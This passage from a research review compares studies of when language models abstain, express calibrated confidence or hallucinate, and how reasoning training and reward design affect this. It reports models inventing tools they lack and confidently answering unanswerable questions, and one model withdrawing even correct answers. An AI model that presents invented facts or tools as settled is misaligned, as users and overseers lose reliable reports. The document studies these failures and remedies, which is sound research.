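Kirichenko and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, and also followed one model through the stages of its training. For the matched pairs, they compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with its parent, Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with its parent, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Each reasoning model could use up to 4,000 tokens for reasoning and another 4,000 for its answer, and the judge saw only the answer. Abstention recall fell by an average of 24% from parent to reasoning model. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets, while s1.1's accuracy on them rose.

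This is probably a real loss of judgment, not just the shift in willingness to answer described above. Most models on the benchmark rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the parent models had few unnecessary abstentions for training to remove, and the F1 score also fell. But the result is an average over two pairs of open models from early 2025.

The second experiment used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The first stage teaches the model to imitate example replies, and the second trains it on preferences between replies. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check, in this case on mathematics and following instructions. The first two stages raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning lowered it in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter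 versions.

Questions with missing context were an exception, because recall on them dropped sharply in the imitation stage, before any reward for right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies included few such questions, so gaps in the training data can apparently harm abstention too.

The third experiment stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with length, but abstention recall did not improve on GSM8K-Abstain and got worse on UMWP, a set of altered math problems. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend. Training can't explain the trend, because the model was the same at every length, but the interruption might. A model cut off after 512 tokens may reply that it hasn't reached an answer, and a judge could count that as an abstention. Unfinished reasoning should raise abstention on answerable questions too, so an evaluator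 can check for this effect by plotting abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions at each length.

Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied o1's effort setting. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the setting works, so the results are hard to interpret, but they are a reason not to assume that longer reasoning lowers abstention in every model.

When the judge also read the working, it found more expressions of doubt there than in the final answers, as in the ladder problem. But counting the working lowered abstention precision, particularly for s1.1, whose method encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps. Much of the doubt in its working was therefore about questions it could answer. Treating every such remark as a sign that the model had spotted a flaw would overstate how often it did.

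A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both standard and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Prompting therefore corrected at least some of the models' failures to abstain, without retraining.

### A reward that never pays for abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward is responsible. The usual reward goes only to right answers, so training never makes an abstention more likely. Ravikumar argues that a model trained this way on GSM8K learns to produce a number every time, and keeps doing so on questions where no number is warranted.

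The explanation best fits the last stage of Tülu 3, which applied such a reward directly. It fits the matched pairs less well because both of those reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions rather than through reinforcement learning of their own. Any influence of the reward must have reached them through those solutions.

That route is plausible, since *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in self-training, where a model writes solutions and then learns from the successful ones. Accuracy improves, but the model becomes overconfident and loses its ability to represent uncertainty. Selecting for success can apparently cause this even when the model learns by imitation, perhaps because a reply of "I don't know" would never be included in the training set.

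Ravikumar says his account would be refuted by an intervention that involved no form of abstention but fixed three problems: the one in AbstentionBench, AI agents' invention of tools, and a problem in the editing of sensitive text. That condition tests his remedy more than his diagnosis. Changing only the reward would test the diagnosis directly.

### Inventing tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to requests they can't fulfil, the equivalent for agents of unanswerable questions. Each request needed a particular tool that the model didn't have, such as one for looking up the current time in Park Forest Village. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each test had 296 requests, and the right response was always to admit that the task was impossible.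 They counted inventing a tool or misusing the irrelevant one as a hallucination.

They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on tool-use tasks, with the same data and reward. One version had to reason before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version.

| Version | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
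|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning first, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning first, then trained on preferred replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The gap between the second and third rows is evidence against blaming the reward alone. Yin and colleagues conclude that the damage is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not reinforcement learning in general. However, the direct version also improved much less on the task, gaining 0.06 compared with 0.23, and it might have hallucinated more if it had improved as much. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the reasoning version every 100 training steps, so a fairer comparison would use an early copy that scored about 0.28, as the direct version did.

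Training on GSM8K, whose problems involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates, so the model had not simply picked up a habit of calling tools. It also had not become much worse at following instructions in general, since its score on IFEval, which tests that ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 after the tool-use training.

Switching on reasoning in a finished model had a smaller effect. Qwen3 has an optional thinking mode, and Yin and colleagues tested two sizes of the model on both kinds of request, with the mode on and off. Hallucination rose with thinking on in all four comparisons, but only the smaller model's increase with an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%, is clearly larger than chance would produce with 296 requests.

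They also looked for a cause inside the model. After the GSM8K training, the similarity between its activations and the original model's stayed above 0.9 on mathematical problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tool requests, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They interpreted this as damage to the model's handling of tools. But they compared tool requests only with mathematics, the subject of the training, so the activations might have changed as much on any other subject.

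Neither remedy worked well. An explicit instruction made almost no difference, unlike the system prompt in AbstentionBench. Training on preferred replies helped, but it erased about half of the improvement on the task and still left more hallucination than before the reasoning training. These two results are not enough to show that the trade-off is fundamental, as Yin and colleagues claim, because neither remedy changed the reward that caused the problem.

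### When working improves confidence

Other evidence suggests that reasoning training helps judgment. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and rated its confidence on a ten-band scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC.

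Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% vs. 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.72 vs. 0.64). The count of 33 may be a little off, because the published tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, which would put six of the comparisons in doubt.

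To find out whether the working was responsible, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the models at 11 evenly spaced points, from before the working began to its end, and asked each time for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the working went on, while the ordinary models' calibration generally did not. The researchers then edited the working of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it for its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

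| Working the model saw | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without its discussion of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most. When a model tries another answer and rejects it, that provides evidence about how secure the first one was. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of right answers above wrong ones, so those phrases mainly helped it choose a sensible confidence percentage.

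The benefit didn't require training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt of GLM-4, an ordinary model, its calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Two other ordinary models also improved. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning didn't reliably help, so length alone doesn't reliably improve confidence estimates.

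These results are compatible with AbstentionBench's. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1 are both derived from Qwen 2.5 32B, so a difference in starting model is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The tests differ more, because Yoon and colleagues explicitly asked for confidence on questions that all had answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would object to faulty questions unprompted. A reasoning model may report low confidence in an answer when asked, but otherwise present the same answer as settled. Results on the video questions in TRAPSBench were also mixed. Reasoning increased unprompted abstention in one family of models and decreased it in another.

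### Paying for calibration

If the usual reward is at fault, a different one should produce better judgment from the same model and the same questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

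reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best on average by stating a confidence of q = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the y term, it could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

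They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained one copy of the model with the usual reward and another with the new one. The last three columns give averages over six other sets of questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
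|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more answers right. It still got 37% of the questions wrong, and a calibration error equal to that share implies that it reported nearly 100% confidence every time. Both copies of the model were trained on questions with missing paragraphs, but only the copy rewarded for expressing doubt learned to do so.

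The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points in mathematics and 1.6 points on other subjects, while calibration error in mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated. But the imitation stage seriously hurt accuracy on other subjects, which was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model.

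RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty, which alone might explain the improvement. Damani and colleagues therefore tested each trained model with and without that analysis. The analysis lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model trained the usual way, and from 0.09 to 0.03 for the RLCR model. Writing about uncertainty helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward.

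### Paying for abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0. Like RLCR, the method compares several attempts at each question. In the earlier example of eight attempts, with two right, five wrong and one abstention, the average score is now (2 − 5)/8, or −0.375. The abstention and the right answers score above that average, so both become more likely. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be positive and the abstention would become less likely. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right, which matches the threshold of 0.5 for L = 1.

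The comparison version scored an abstention the same as an error. Wei and colleagues also tried two other scores for abstaining, one between those of the two versions and one above both. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with search results supplied, on CRAG, the set of factual questions they used for training. The thresholds and two of the accuracy figures are calculated from the published numbers.

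| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as an error) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 56.6% + 1.1 = 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The accuracy in the −0.5 row is written as a sum to show that it is only 1.1 points above the row below. At each step down the table, the model gives up some right answers along with the wrong ones. About 17% of the answers it gave up between thresholds of 0 and 0.25 were right, compared with 13% for the next step and 63% for the last. A model that followed the thresholds exactly would give up answers with a 0–25% chance of being right at the first of these steps, then 25–50%, then 50–75%. The figures are rough because they compare separate training runs, but the reward seems to control the model's caution fairly closely.

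Wei and colleagues prefer 0 points because that version scores highest when a wrong answer cancels a right one. That score has the same threshold as the reward, so the result is roughly what one would expect. A hospital might reasonably prefer the last row.

The behaviour carried over to other questions. Giving abstention a reward of 0 instead of −1 cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%, averaged over CRAG and three datasets the model hadn't trained on. The more cautious model does better overall if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On GSM8K, the more cautious model gave slightly more right answers than the original model (84.6% compared with 83.0%) and fewer wrong ones (12.7% compared with 16.3%).

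Some of the lost accuracy may be over-abstention rather than lost competence, which a run with a stated penalty of 0 would show.

EpiCaR applies a similar idea to self-training by teaching the model to evaluate its own solutions as well as write them. Yeom and colleagues report that it improved accuracy and calibration over standard methods for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, mainly those with at least 3 billion parameters. The improved confidence estimates also saved computing, since ten solutions weighted by confidence matched the accuracy of a majority vote over thirty from STaR, an established self-training method.

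### Long factual answers and newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models and short answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. A simulated user followed each of the 950 opening questions with two more. Except in programming, the models had to cite sources, and a language model with web access checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that failed.

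Switching on effective reasoning lowered this rate, but more reasoning effort didn't necessarily lower it further. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* adds that DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model, and that more reasoning led to longer answers with more claims. Since the rate is averaged over claims, it doesn't show whether longer answers contain more false claims in total. At a 40% hallucination rate, an answer with 10 claims contains 4 false ones, and an answer with 20 contains 8. An evaluator of long answers should report both the rate and the number of false claims per answer.

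The later turns of a conversation also need checking, because between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later. The choice of questions matters too. In a separate test, models tended to abstain when asked about invented things but gave false answers about obscure real ones.

*HalluWorld* (2026) compares two recent models more closely. On its hardest cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 17.8% in the version marked "T", which appears to mean thinking, and 19.5% in the version without that mark. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 17.9% and 20.0%. Each model did better with thinking in seven of the twelve groups of cases and worse in three or four, so the benefit is small and uneven.

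None of this repeats AbstentionBench's matched comparison on a 2026 frontier model. The benchmark's finding stands for the open models it tested, but it is unclear whether reasoning still lowers abstention in current models. Developers could help settle this in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, by giving abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions with reasoning on and off. A single hallucination rate for the finished model doesn't show what reasoning changed.

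### Whether to blame the reasoning or the reward

The evidence on confidence contradicts the claim that reasoning itself harms judgment. Ordinary models became better calibrated when prompted to weigh alternatives, and RLCR produced a model that reasons at length and expresses its doubts far better than the model it was trained from. The evidence more strongly supports the narrower claim that rewarding only right answers harms judgment. Damani and colleagues and Wei and colleagues each changed the reward while keeping the model and questions the same, and judgment changed a great deal.

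Yin and colleagues' experiment is the main evidence that the reward alone doesn't explain the damage, because the same reward did far more damage when the model reasoned first. Long reasoning may amplify whatever behaviour the reward favours. A model that has learned to always reach an answer can use the extra text to invent missing facts, as s1.1 did with the ladder, while a model that is rewarded for admitting doubt can use it to check whether the facts are there.

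An experiment with four copies of one model could separate the effect of reasoning at length from the effect of the reward. Two copies would learn to answer directly and two to reason at length. Within each pair, one would receive the usual reward and the other would also be rewarded for abstaining when that was justified. The evaluator would stop training when the copies reached the same accuracy on questions they were forced to answer. The evaluator would then give them pairs of questions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, with no hint that abstaining was allowed. If the usual reward causes poor judgment, both copies trained with it should abstain too little. If reasoning at length causes it, both copies that reason at length should abstain too little. If reasoning amplifies the effect of the reward, the copy that reasons at length with the usual reward should do worst of the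 four, and the copy that reasons at length and is rewarded for abstaining should do best.

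## Deciding whether a claimed separation holds

A developer may report that a model's good judgment doesn't depend on its competence. A high score on a test of judgment isn't enough to establish this, because the score could have a much simpler explanation. An assessor can test the most likely explanations with five checks.

| Check | The claim is in trouble if |
|---|---|
| Simple policies | A program that always abstains, never abstains, or abstains at a fixed rate in each topic scores about as well |
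| Rewording | The score changes a lot when the assessor paraphrases the questions or instructions |
| New subject | The score falls to near chance in a subject outside the original test |
| New penalty | The model answers the same questions whatever an error costs |
| Matched forced accuracy | The advantage over another model vanishes when both get the same share of questions right |

Some tests can't distinguish good judgment from constant caution. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a set of 100 questions that all call for abstention, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. Its other test was more informative because it also included answerable questions, and the instruction to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline 10% of those. Constant confidence can also look like judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*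 gives the example of a model that gets 80% of questions right and always claims to know the answer, so it seems to assess itself correctly 80% of the time. Pramono and colleagues ran six such policies through their scoring formula, including one that answers every answerable question correctly and never abstains, and all six scored zero.

Abstaining at a fixed rate for each topic is harder to spot. If medicine is a model's weakest subject and it declines a random half of medical questions but no others, it will withhold a larger share of its errors than of its right answers without assessing any of them. Real models seem to do more than this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain even when the researchers controlled for each question's difficulty and a numerical summary of its content.

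Prompt wording can change which model scores higher. On Pramono and colleagues' video problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.20 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, but Flash scored 0.47 and Pro 0.56 when it did. Just asking for the reply in a structured format raised the abstention rate of Qwen3-VL's reasoning version on answerable problems from 1.4% to 6.5%.

Results also often fail to carry over to new subjects. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the task and domain. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Abstention also depends on why a question can't be answered. On video problems about unpredictable processes, GPT-5 Pro abstained 24% of the time when the question itself was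 impossible, but only 0.4% of the time when the video stopped before the outcome.

A handful of answers can also create a large difference between a model's scores in two areas. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items in six areas. In five of the areas, each model answered each item and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The score is again J, the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.08 in one area and 0.93 in another. But it got 86 of the 88 items in the second area right, so the 0.93 corresponds to withdrawing both of its wrong answers and 6 of its right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, it would have scored 0.43.

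Matching on forced accuracy matters because a measure of judgment can change with accuracy even when a model's confidence stays the same. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions. Each model tended to have a higher calibration error on the sets where it was less accurate. The correlations between accuracy and calibration error ranged from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for an early Gemini reasoning model. A model whose confidence is constant and too high, like the invented model A, can produce this pattern.

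### Checking one report

Suppose a developer retrains a model and claims that its judgment has improved independently of its competence. The test has 500 history questions and 500 medical ones, all answerable, and the prompt states a penalty of L = 1. The developer makes the model guess after each abstention. The figures are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
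| Wrong answers withheld | 52% | 60% |
| Right answers withheld | 22% | 15% |
| J | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Abstaining at the same rate on everything would give a J of 0, so it can't explain the new version's J. To test whether the rate depends only on the subject, the assessor asks for the new version's results in each subject.

| Subject | Right when forced | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Abstention rate |
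|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 450 of 500 | 15 of 50 | 20 of 450 | 7% |
| Medicine | 250 of 500 | 165 of 250 | 85 of 250 | 50% |

A program that gave the same answers but abstained at random on 7% of history questions and 50% of medical ones would have a J of about 0.20, so the topic alone could account for nearly half of the model's 0.45. But J is 0.26 within history and 0.32 within medicine, so the model can also tell some of its errors from its right answers within each subject. It scores 47.5 points per 100 questions, compared with 40 if it answered everything. The claim passes this check, but the overall J of 0.45 overstates how well the model tells its errors from its right answers within a subject.

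When the assessor then paraphrases all the questions and instructions, J is 0.43. The margin of error is about ±0.06, so this is no real change. On 1,000 law questions, J is 0.35, which is lower but well above zero.

At L = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. It still answers 700 questions, compared with 715 at L = 1, and gets 588 right and 112 wrong. It therefore scores (588 − 3 × 112)/10, or about 25 points per 100 questions. A rule based only on topic, which answers every history question and declines every medical one, would score (450 − 3 × 50)/10, or 30. Because the model scores lower than this rule, the results don't support a claim that it acts well on its judgment when errors are heavily penalized. Its confidence might still be good enough for outside software to apply the threshold.

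The claim of independence fails when the two versions are compared at the same accuracy. The assessor draws harder history and medical questions from a larger bank, so that the new version gets 50% right, as the old one did. The new version's J is then 0.31, and the old version's is 0.30. The margin of error on the difference is about ±0.08, which rules out an improvement as large as the 0.15 in the report. When the old version gets easier questions and answers 70% correctly, its J rises to 0.44. The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "independently", though the developer can still truthfully say that the new version withholds more of its errors, which is what users will notice.

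### One ability or two

A critic could object that the two abilities can't be separated, because recognizing that a conclusion is unwarranted is itself reasoning. To notice that the ladder problem has no answer, a solver has to work out that the speed of the top depends on the ladder's length. Similarly, finding the gap in a false proof can take ordinary algebra. One such proof starts from a = b, derives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b), cancels (a − b) from both sides and concludes that 2 = 1. To catch the error, a solver has to notice that a − b is 0 and that dividing by 0 isn't allowed. On this view, a model that accepts the proof is just worse at algebra than its scores on standard exercises suggested.

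Signal detection theory gives the critic some support. In that theory, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence, so better evidence improves both.

The evidence for two abilities comes mainly from models that detect a problem and answer anyway. For example, s1.1 wrote in its working that the ladder's length was missing, but answered anyway. Its reasoning was sufficient, and it failed at the step from doubt to abstention. Prompts can also change how often a model abstains with little effect on its accuracy, as they did on the video problems. In Cacioli's study of four small models, raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, lowered accuracy, but in three of the models confidence remained about as informative as before.

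Both sides are probably right about different parts of the task. Detecting a missing premise overlaps heavily with reasoning, but deciding what to do about it doesn't have to. With a half-remembered date, both noticing the doubt and deciding how to respond may involve little reasoning. An evaluator can roughly estimate the overlap by running each incomplete question twice, once as written and once with a request to name any missing fact. A model that can't name the fact even when asked probably has a reasoning problem. If it names the fact when asked but otherwise answers as if nothing were missing, the problem is more likely its judgment, though the request also hints that something is missing.

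### Correlations across many models

If the same ability underlies both reasoning and judging when a conclusion is warranted, models that are better at one should generally be better at the other. Researchers usually look for this pattern with factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying variables can account for the correlations among many scores.

Several such studies have found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 66%, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor of intelligence in people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*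 (2025) reports that one factor fitted its leaderboard scores so well that any further factors would have been almost perfectly correlated. However, Burnell and colleagues identified three factors in a sample of 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

These results provide little evidence about judgment, because the scores mostly measure how often models are right. The results show that different kinds of competence rise together. A more useful analysis would also score calibration, discrimination, and abstention on paired questions.

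The correlation between accuracy and calibration depends heavily on how calibration is measured. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, compared accuracy on MMLU with two measures of calibration. Across chat models, the correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for RMS calibration error. Part of the 0.96 correlation arises because the Brier score includes a base-rate term that depends on accuracy. The same would be true for models newer than those tested, which date from 2024 or earlier.

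In the same study, general capability correlated at 0.77 with scores on the BBQ questions that supply enough information to answer, and at −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous ones, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. This is limited evidence about abstention, because BBQ is designed to measure social bias.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their results include evidence both for and against a separation. Larger models generally had more reliable confidence, and the smallest models' confidence was often close to random. But GPT-4.1 was accurate yet poorly calibrated, and the less accurate Qwen3-235B had reliable confidence.

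They also found an apparent separation that wasn't real. When a second model rated how hesitant each answer sounded, small models' hesitancy seemed unusually good at predicting their errors. This was because the small models often ignored the instructions. The second model rated those replies as highly uncertain, and many of them happened to be wrong.

Cacioli makes the bolder claim that, on his battery of tests, ranking models by accuracy largely inverted their ranking by how selectively they withdrew answers. His published ranks don't support this. He lists only 12 of the 19 models he ranked, but whatever the order of the other seven, the rank correlation must lie between −0.27 and 0.04. Two independent abilities would produce a correlation close to zero like this, whereas an inversion would have suggested a trade-off. However, random error also pulls correlations towards zero, and there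 was plenty of it because the more accurate models gave only a few wrong answers in each area.

### What a dissociation would show

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is strong and the other is weak, or one changes while the other doesn't. If a model reasons well but judges badly, reasoning ability isn't enough for good judgment. Judgment could still be a harder use of the same ability, one the model hasn't yet mastered. If a model reasons badly but judges well, good judgment doesn't require much reasoning ability. Finding both kinds of model is stronger evidence of separate abilities than finding either alone, because judgment can't be both harder and easier than reasoning.

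In Cacioli's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 6th for accuracy but last for choosing which answers to withdraw, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and 2nd for choosing what to withdraw. But Gemini kept about 97% of its answers, so it may have been able to detect errors and still kept nearly everything. DeepSeek R1 did the opposite, withdrawing more than 90% of its answers in every area, including four areas in which all of them were right. Gemini and DeepSeek each treated nearly all their answers the same way, which is poor judgment in practice but doesn't show whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

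Payoffs can also create a misleading dissociation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the 19 models at withdrawing its errors, yet when it could ask for a hint before answering, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as Sonnet monitoring its answers without regulating its behaviour. But a hint halved the credit for a right answer, so asking for one made sense only if Sonnet was less than 50% likely to be right without it. Its average score of 0.91 implies it was right about nine times in ten.

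Changing how one model is trained gives better evidence of a separation than comparing different models. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the usual reward improved accuracy but not AUROC, and adding a reward for calibration improved AUROC with almost no change in accuracy, so training can change competence and judgment separately. A single mechanism could still produce both the answer and the doubt, with the reward determining whether the model reports the doubt, so the result doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

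### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) also give a mathematical argument about the link between reasoning and admitting ignorance. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, they prove that a program that always answers, however someone phrases the question, must sometimes be wrong, even on problems that a narrower program always gets right.

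The theorem treats an AI as a computer program that accepts questions of any length, and it holds even if the program has unlimited time and memory. *Consistent reasoning* means giving a right answer to every sentence that describes the same problem. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates, and the question is how long to give each to minimize the total time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to give only the faster treatment, for 2 seconds. Consistent reasoning is difficult here because a question can state a rate in many ways, such as "1/2" or a short program that calculates the rate to as many decimal places as required.

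A simplified version of the argument shows why errors are unavoidable. Suppose the first rate is 1/2 and the question gives a program for computing the second. The AI runs the program and gets 0.5, followed by zeros for as many digits as it computes. If the rates are equal, either treatment is a correct answer, but a later digit might show that one is slightly faster. An AI that always answers must eventually stop and choose. Someone who knows its code can write a program that simulates the AI, produces zeros until the AI chooses a treatment, and then makes that treatment the slower one. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write any number of such questions, each only a few thousand characters longer than the AI's own code.

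This trick doesn't work if each problem has only one permitted wording. The collection contains just one problem with more than one right answer, so a program can recognise that problem by its text. For the others, it can keep calculating digits until the two rates differ. Paradoxically, accepting more wordings of the same problems makes errors inevitable, and no separate checking program can reliably detect them, even with a correct solution to compare against.

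The solution is to allow the program to output "I don't know". If it finds a digit at which the rates differ within a set time limit, it outputs an answer with a proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with a long enough limit it solves every problem that has a single right answer.

The *"I don't know" function* assigns 1 to each question the program can eventually answer and 0 to each question on which it would always give up. No program can calculate this function, because it would have to establish that two endless strings of digits never differ. It can only approximate the function from below, by starting each question at 0 and permanently changing it to 1 if a difference turns up. Mathematicians call problems that allow this Σ₁. The program therefore can't identify in advance the questions it will never answer, so it needs a time limit.

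The theorem doesn't settle whether there are one or two abilities. In this program, the same search for a differing digit yields both the answer and the grounds for giving it, which favours the view that there is one ability. But the program also needs a rule for when to stop, and improving the search doesn't provide that rule.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to present language models. As Ravikumar points out, nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the required sense, and a model may answer one wording correctly and get a paraphrase wrong. Language models also accept questions only up to a fixed length, while the questions in the proof are about as long as the AI's code, which for a large model would include many gigabytes of learned parameters. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the code that handles basic arithmetic counts, but a language model has no obvious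 separate part for arithmetic. They also argue that an AI equal to a person couldn't have a length limit, but that argument is about future systems.

The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary questions, since a program can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. The program's "I don't know" also differs from the abstention that evaluators measure, because the program answers only when it has a proof, while a calibrated model answering at 90% confidence is wrong about one time in ten.

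### Reporting both without proving two causes

Even if the abilities overlap, reporting them separately can still be useful. Doctors record both height and weight because neither can replace the other, even though the two rise together and share many causes. A second measure is worth publishing if it could change the decision of someone who already knows the first. A Brier score that correlates with accuracy at 0.96 will seldom do that. The three indexes in RadLE 2.0 can, because each ranked a different model first.

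Separate scores for reasoning and for judging when a conclusion is warranted also help a developer decide whether to change the prompt or reward, or instead make the model better at the subject. That choice doesn't depend on whether the model has one underlying ability or two.

A developer whose claim fails the check at matched accuracy can still publish a useful result. In the invented report, the developer could say that the new version got 70% of the questions right when forced to answer and, at a stated penalty of 1, withheld 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones.
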